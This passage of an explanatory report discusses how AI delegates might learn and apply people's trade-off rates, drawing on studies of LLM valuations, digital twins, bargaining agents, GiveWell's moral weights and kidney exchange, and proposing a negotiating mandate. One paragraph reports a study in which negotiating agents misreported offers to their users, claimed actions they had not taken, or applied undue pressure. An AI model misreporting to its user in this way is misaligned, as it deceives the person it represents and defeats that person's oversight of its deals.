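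Like Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini recommended yes at almost any price, including 87% of the time at $3,000 for a household earning $75,000. Alexander and Kling had not yet tested whether these two models simply lean towards "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the water was far away but hardly at all when it was local. In five of eight comparisons, they also valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the one local watershed inside it. The two newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, made neither mistake. In every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, these models' valuations fell with distance and never fell when the programme grew or income rose.

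But both models' valuations of the programmes were far higher than people's. The table compares some of these valuations with averages from the original survey, in dollars a year at an income of $75,000. "One level" is one step on a six-level scale of water quality.

| Programme | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, local watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| One level, distant watershed | $165 | $462 | $925 |
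| One level, whole region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |

The inflation varies by programme, so it also distorts the exchange rates between programmes. Across all nine programmes, Sonnet 5's values ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 times the human averages, and Terra's from 3.6 to 8.4 times. People valued the regional programme in the table 1.8 times as much as the distant one, while Sonnet 5's ratio was 3.2.

The tests missed this because an adviser can pass them with values that are far too high. Suppose a household would pay $300 a year for a programme, and its adviser always uses four times the household's true values. The adviser's support still falls as the tax rises, and it gives higher values to bigger programmes and richer households, so it passes every test. But it also recommends yes at a tax of $800 a year, which leaves the household $500 a year worse off. A simple rule, such as a fixed share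 of income reduced for distance, could pass as well.

Coherence and fidelity can even conflict. The human averages were slightly lower for the whole region than for the local watershed in all three comparisons, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. An adviser that reproduced those averages exactly would narrowly fail a coherence test that Sonnet 5 and Terra passed.

The study also couldn't have measured how faithfully the models represented a particular household, because it gave them little more than the household's size, income and watershed. Two families that matched on these details would get the same advice, even if one fished in the river every weekend and the other never went near it. To check whether an agent represents someone faithfully, researchers have to compare its answers with that person's own.

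### Interviews and digital twins

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for American homeowners. An AI interviewer running on GPT-5.1 asked 139 people about replacing windows and doors and followed up on their answers. Another 154 people recorded answers to fixed questions on the same topics, and professional interviewers spoke to 24 more. Each group cost about $5,000 at market prices.

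People spoke to the AI interviewer for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for the fixed questions. For the same budget, the AI interviews revealed 238 different customer needs, the fixed questions 188, and the professionals 109. The professionals did about as well per interview but cost five times as much.

The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each person in the first two groups by giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that person's interview, demographic details and answers to some personality questions. Each twin had to predict how the person had rated real advertisements on five-point scales and ranked marketing claims.

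| Information given to the twin | Average error in ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | about 1.1 points | 63% to 66% |
| Everything, with fixed questions | 1.03 points | 67% |
| Everything, with an AI interview | 1.03 points | 67% |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order, so the twins had some information about their counterparts. Most of it came from demographics, and the longer conversations added nothing measurable. Predictions were worse when people's reasons had not come up in the interview and when the twin's reasoning differed from the person's. The twins tended to deliberate about pictures and videos that people had reacted to quickly. Giving the twin the person's response to one similar advertisement made the predicted ratings more accurate.

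Nobody in this study traded one thing off against another, and a stronger model might make better twins. Still, the results suggest that an hour of conversation about her values is unlikely to give Ana's delegate a trade-off rate. The delegate would probably learn more from her decision on one deal like those it will negotiate.

Other projects have let agents act on what people say in interviews. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, from December 2025, the AI model Claude interviewed employees about which belongings they might sell, then AI agents did all the trading. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI-agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with budgets of $100 each, and the interviews covered target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Unlike participants in most bargaining experiments, these people had real preferences about things they owned. But it is far easier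 to state a target price for an old bicycle than to say how many households would make up for losing a hectare of forest.

People may also trust an agent more because they helped make it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes interviews of up to an hour in which participants refined and tested an agent that might one day choose their energy tariff. Its full title includes a warning that taking part may lead to too much trust. If so, Ana's feeling that her delegate understands her is poor evidence that it does, and she should judge it by its choices.

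### AI stand-ins for survey respondents

If a model could predict what people like Ana would choose, her delegate might not need to ask her much. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published political conjoint studies. They gave AI models each original participant's demographic details and the same choices. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen partly because they are cheap and fast.

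All five models closely matched how often people had chosen profiles with each feature. They also usually got the direction of a feature's effect right, such as whether it made a candidate more or less popular. They were much worse at estimating the size of the effects, with a typical error that was often more than 5 percentage points, the size of the median effect in a review of 15 well-known studies of this kind. None of the models met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices. Results for subgroups were unreliable, and switching to another model often changed an estimate by more than its margin of error.

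The models may have done as well as they did partly because their training data included the published results. Hung and colleagues therefore treat their findings as an upper limit on how well these models perform, though they expect that better models could exceed it. They think AI stand-ins could be useful for testing a questionnaire before people answer it.

Studies of willingness to pay have also had mixed results. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's estimates for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human values. If one feature came out at 64% and the other at 90%, the rate between them would be about 30% too low or 40% too high, depending on which is divided by the other. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT models' estimates were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign. Training the models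 on people's choices in the same product category corrected the sign and roughly corrected the size. Ana's fund would need to collect choices from donors first, so the stand-ins would extend a survey but not replace it.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates at the bargaining table

People can use an agent well or badly even when it has the right rate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped in a different way in each. As an adviser, it suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the move the player had planned. As a delegate, it moved for the player without asking. Players could also ignore the AI.

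Most players didn't want to give up control. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none. But only the delegate seemed to improve results. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible gain from trade, and groups with access to delegates achieved about 8 percentage points more. This difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (adjusted p = 0.10). The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomised one because the groups without AI came from the earlier experiment.

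Zhu and colleagues think that the adviser and the coach helped less than the delegate because players changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. In games with an adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion created about 20% more value than those that players proposed on their own. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the AI took more than 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice. The delegate acted without needing players to consider advice.

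The experimenters randomly assigned what each colour of chip was worth to each player and paid bonuses accordingly. This let them measure gains exactly, but it removed the problem of finding out what people want. A player who rejected a trade that would have earned her more was making a mistake, but if Ana rejects a recommended trade, she may have noticed something about her values that her delegate has no information about.

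In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the user stays involved in an agent's negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some, the agent received a full written account of its user's preferences. In others, it had to consult the user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve the final deal.

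Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average than agents with complete written instructions. The gain was about half as large when the user was consulted at the start and then left everything to the agent, and there was no gain when the user gave no real input at any stage. The gains came mostly from haggling over a single price or sum of money. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games most like Ana's negotiation, where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently.

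Agents that consulted a user could also mislead that user. In 14.3% of games with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to the user, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or applied pressure without good reason. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agent earned, so Ana couldn't detect it from the final deal. She would need to compare the other donors' actual offers with her delegate's account of them.

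## Writing measured rates into a delegate's mandate

A delegate can't work out from a measured rate which deals it may settle alone, or what to do about answers that look like mistakes. A charity funder and a team of kidney-exchange researchers both turned people's answers into working weights, and neither used the answers unchanged.

### From a survey in Ghana and Kenya to a funder's weights

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the problem of comparing programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that give cash to poor families. GiveWell funds both, so it has to decide how many years of doubled income are worth as much as a life. It calls such rates moral weights. Until 2019 it used the median of its staff's opinions. Then it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya.

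Interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, people said they would pay $204 for a child under five to have the medicine and $169 for someone older. Giving the medicine to 200 people would prevent one death on average, so IDinsight multiplied these amounts by 200 to get about $40,800 and $33,800 per death prevented. It then divided by $286, roughly what a recipient of cash aid consumes in a year, to get weights of 143 and 118.

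People also chose between programmes for their community. One might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. As the number of families rose, 54% of people switched to the programme that gave more cash. Another 8% always chose more cash, and 38% always chose the extra life, even against $10 million in cash.

| Value of preventing one death (doubling one person's consumption for a year = 1) | Child under five | Anyone older |
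|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's weights, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell moved only part of the way towards the survey's results, partly because it doubted that people had understood the questions. Only 34% of respondents knew at first that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000. In an earlier trial with 94 people, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so the value of a life calculated from the better vaccine would have been a fifteenth as high. The results from the choices between programmes also depended heavily on the people who never switched, who made up 52% of the sample in Ghana and 24% in Kenya. Dividing each country's estimate by $286 gives weights of about 700 for Ghana and 51 for Kenya. Given so much uncertainty,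 GiveWell treated all deaths equally, even though respondents cared more about young children, and picked a round number to show that the figure wasn't precise.

The next year it adjusted the weights for age, mainly by surveying about 70 of its largest donors, and kept the average at 100. GiveWell (2020) accepts that people who valued a life at more than $10 million may have meant it, but considers such answers "not helpful for resource allocation". That may be true for an organisation that has to divide a budget, but calling the answers unhelpful is still a moral judgement by the funder, not the correction of an error. Ana's delegate has less justification for making such a judgement. If she wouldn't give up a certain piece of forest for any number of households, her mandate should rule out that trade.

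It is unclear how much the survey affected funding. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits it with moving money towards health charities, especially those that save young children. GiveWell wrote in 2019 that the new weights had no major effect on that year's recommendations. Both could be right if the survey's effect came after 2019.

In September 2025, GiveWell (2025) added another rate for programmes that raise incomes. It would count a life as worth only 50 years of doubled income, because some donors, staff and recipients care more about income than GiveWell's standard weights imply. It set aside up to $10 million for the first year, less than 3% of what it had directed in 2024. GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* (2026) still refers to a separate threshold for these programmes. So a funder can act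 on two rates without deciding which is correct, as long as it limits how much money depends on the less established one.

### Weights that only break ties

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors don't match them, and software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's views to break the ties.

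They first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and shouldn't consider. From the three most popular answers they built eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers gave each patient a score p, chosen so that

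chance of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂).

This is the logit formula for two options, with p in place of exp(V). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts people will choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236).

Software that maximised the total score would save one healthy patient rather than four with cancer in remission, because the four patients' scores of 0.236 each add up to less than the healthy patient's score of 1. No respondent endorsed that choice, since every question offered one kidney to one of two people. The scores measure how reliably people favour one patient over another, not how many patients they would give up to save her. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that allowed the maximum number of transplants.

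In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. With the scores, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of this difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. So errors in the size of the scores did little harm here, though errors in their order could have. The researchers still don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange, partly because the respondents had no expert advice on matters such as how serious skin cancer in remission is.

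Ana's delegate could likewise use a rough rate to choose between two proposals that would each increase both hectares and households. It needs a rate based on questions about quantities before it gives up some of one cause for more of the other.

### Ana's mandate, step by step

The mandate below is an illustration. It starts from the 400 households per 1,000 hectares implied by Ana's invented answers to choice cards.

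With only that number, the delegate would give up as many as 400 households to gain 1,000 hectares, and accept as few as 400 to lose them. Ana probably wants more for giving up forest than she would pay to gain it, so she needs a buying price and a selling price. Tunçel and Hammitt's average ratio between the two, across all kinds of goods, was 3.28. To place the prices at equal proportions below and above 400, the delegate divides and multiplies by the square root of 3.28, which is about 1.81:

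400 ÷ 1.81 = 221  and  400 × 1.81 = 724.

This borrowed ratio shows only the order of magnitude, because it comes from groups of people trading goods for money. With the same study's ratio for environmental goods, 6.23, the two rates would be about 160 and 1,000. Ana's rate of 400 also may not lie in the middle. It is better for the delegate to ask her for both rates directly. The rest of the example assumes it did, and that her answers worked out at 221 and 724 households per 1,000 hectares.

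Those answers contain random error. Suppose she has answered each question on several days, and the variation suggests each average could be off by 20% either way. The delegate should then act alone only when the decision would be the same across that whole range.

| Households per 1,000 hectares | Accept | Ask Ana | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| To gain forest | gives up fewer than 177 | 177 to 265 | gives up more than 265 |
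| To lose forest | receives more than 869 | 579 to 869 | receives fewer than 579 |

The mandate also needs a limit on quantity. If the questions covered gains and losses of 100 to 300 hectares from the present plan, the delegate may settle changes of up to 300 hectares, counting all deals since Ana last reviewed the plan. Without a running total, another donor could split a 900-hectare change into nine small deals, and the delegate would accept the last at the rate Ana gave for the first.

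Before it negotiates, the delegate should check whether her rates contradict each other. Her buying and selling prices don't, but a contradiction can arise when she also gives prices in money. Suppose she has said that she would give up 100 hectares if the fund received $20, and would pay $1 to help one more household. The delegate could give up 22 households for 100 hectares, exchange the hectares for $20, and spend the $20 on 20 households. The fund would have the same forest as before and help two fewer households.

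Finally, the delegate must come back to Ana when

- the price falls in one of the two middle ranges
- the total change would exceed 300 hectares
- two of her rates conflict
- the deal involves something her rates don't cover, such as a year's delay, which the delegate would otherwise value by its own defaults
- the deal would be hard to undo, or her answers are more than six months old.

### Three offers

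Here are three offers, each with the decision a delegate would make with only the single rate of 400 and the one it would make under the mandate above.

| Offer | Households per 1,000 hectares | Single rate | Ranges and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 200 hectares, give up 30 households | 150 | Accept | Accept |
| Lose 200 hectares, gain 100 households | 500 | Accept | Refuse |
| Gain 600 hectares, give up 90 households | 150 | Accept | Ask Ana |

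Gaining 200 hectares for 30 households is a good enough deal that the delegate can accept it under the safeguards without asking her. At 45 households, or 225 per 1,000 hectares, the delegate would have had to ask. That deal would probably have been almost neutral for her, since she would trade at most about 44 households for 200 hectares.

Whether the delegate should give up 200 hectares of forest for 100 households depends on why Ana's selling price is so high. If losing forest matters that much to her, she needs about 145 households in return, and a delegate using the single rate would leave her 45 short. If she named a high price only out of caution and would settle on 400 after some thought, 80 households would be enough, and a delegate that refused the trade would miss a gain worth 20 households.

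Nobody asked Ana about a change as large as the 600 hectares on offer. At her measured rate for gaining hectares, they are worth 133 households, which would give her a net gain equivalent to 43 households. If each hectare is worth only half as much to her in a change this large, the 600 hectares are worth 66 households and she would have a net loss of 24. The delegate can ask her, but the other donor may withdraw the offer while it waits for her answer.

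### How much to leave to the delegate

The best argument for a narrow mandate is that other donors choose which deals to propose. Suppose Ana would give up at most 300 households for 1,000 hectares, but her delegate uses 400. A donor who works out the delegate's rate can ask for 390 and has no reason to ask for less. The delegate's mistakes then won't cancel out over many deals, because other donors will tend to propose the deals where its rate is wrong in their favor. Shahidi and colleagues expect more attempts to exploit agents' decision rules as markets come to depend on agents.

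A narrow mandate also has a drawback. Under Ana's, the delegate refuses every offer between 265 and 579 households per 1,000 hectares, whether the offer adds forest or gives it up. In the mug experiments, a smaller gap prevented most of the expected trades. A delegate that turns down every change is also making a value judgment, because it acts as if the present mix were the best available. GiveWell makes a similar point about donors, that anyone who gives to one charity instead of another is using moral weights, whether or not they write them down.

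Frequent questions defeat part of the purpose of having a delegate. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents even for decisions of slightly lower quality if they save enough effort, and they see knowing when to defer as a central problem in designing agents. The offer of 600 hectares shows how a delegate might decide whether to ask. Let q be the chance that the deal is bad for Ana, and suppose that one offer in four lapses while she thinks and that she always decides correctly. On average, asking her saves q × 24 households by avoiding bad deals and loses (1 − q) × ¼ × 43 by letting good ones lapse. These are equal when q is about 31%, so the delegate should ask only if q is higher than that. The threshold rises somewhat if the value of her time is included.

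The delegate can also consider how likely her answer is to change anything. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell estimated only a 15% chance that the results of a new survey, if it funded one, would change its main ratio (then 116 to 1 for children under five) by more than half.

When the delegate asks for Ana's approval, it should show her the present plan, the proposed plan and the real offer, and ask her to choose between the plans before it reveals what her rates imply. If it only gives her a button to confirm, she might readily approve a bad deal. In the larger of the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time, far less often than they contradicted themselves on the difficult pairs.

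A reasonable compromise is to let the delegate try the uncertain rate on a small scale first, much as GiveWell did with its second threshold. Ana might let it use the single rate of 400 for deals totalling no more than 50 hectares. If her selling price is really 724, giving up all 50 hectares for 20 households would leave her about 16 households short. That loss is limited, and reviewing the deals with her would help show which rate is closer.

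### Correcting her answers or letting her revise them

If one of Ana's answers seems biased, the delegate could correct the number without telling her, for example by cutting a stated $40 to $30 to allow for hypothetical bias. This saves her time and can correct for influences she wouldn't notice, such as an arbitrary starting number. But the correction is estimated from groups, and Ana may not have overstated anything.

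A correction can also remove something she cares about. In 2025, IDinsight repeated its questions in Kenya and India with time to think, better checks of understanding and warnings about hypothetical answers. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, none of these changes made people's preferences more consistent, and about a quarter still said that no amount of cash would outweigh one more child's life, many of them citing moral principles. Some may have been saying what they thought sounded right, but these results make it hard to dismiss all such answers as a flaw in the survey.

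*Beyond current guidelines*, the paper on Austria's federal forests, suggests the more cautious approach of testing for biases within the survey itself and reporting several estimates instead of one corrected figure. Ana's delegate could work out each decision with and without the correction, and ask her only when the two decisions differ.

The alternative is to show people their inconsistencies and let them decide what to change. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did this with 596 Cornell students who had made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. After the students reconsidered, their choices on average followed almost all the standard rules of rational choice more closely.

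In an experiment with real money, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People accepted the standard rules 85% of the time and their deliberately unreasonable opposites only 10% of the time. When people's own choices later broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Many changed the choices, which suggests they saw those choices as mistakes.

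*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) limits that conclusion by reanalysing the data one rule at a time. Some people change an answer just because someone asks about it, so the researchers checked whether people revised more often to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite. They clearly did so for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that adding or removing other options shouldn't change which of two a person prefers. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules.

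Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the unreasonable rules, which might have made the standard ones look better, and let people revisit all their choices, not only the conflicting ones. Nearly 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were deliberate, meaning that people kept the choice and rejected the rule in the end. Regret may be one reason. Someone might turn down a gamble with better odds to avoid the chance of winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid €30. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, which conflicts with Bayle and colleagues' finding. The gambles may explain part of the difference, because Herweg and colleagues chose ones likely to bring out reasons such as regret.

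Software could instead repair the inconsistencies by itself. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers making a person's stated preferences consistent by changing as few of them as possible. If Ana prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences would make them consistent, but her answers don't show which one she would take back. For preferences between gambles, the author finds neither of the two proposed ways of representing inconsistency satisfactory.

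So it is better for Ana to make the repair, but the delegate has to avoid steering her. It should show her all the relevant answers, not only the suspicious ones, without suggesting which is wrong, and let her leave them as they are. It should keep her original answers in case she later feels that she gave in to pressure. If she leaves a contradiction in place, the delegate can respect it in any single choice she makes herself. When it trades on its own, it should refuse any deal that would complete a cycle of trades and leave the fund with the same forest and fewer households.
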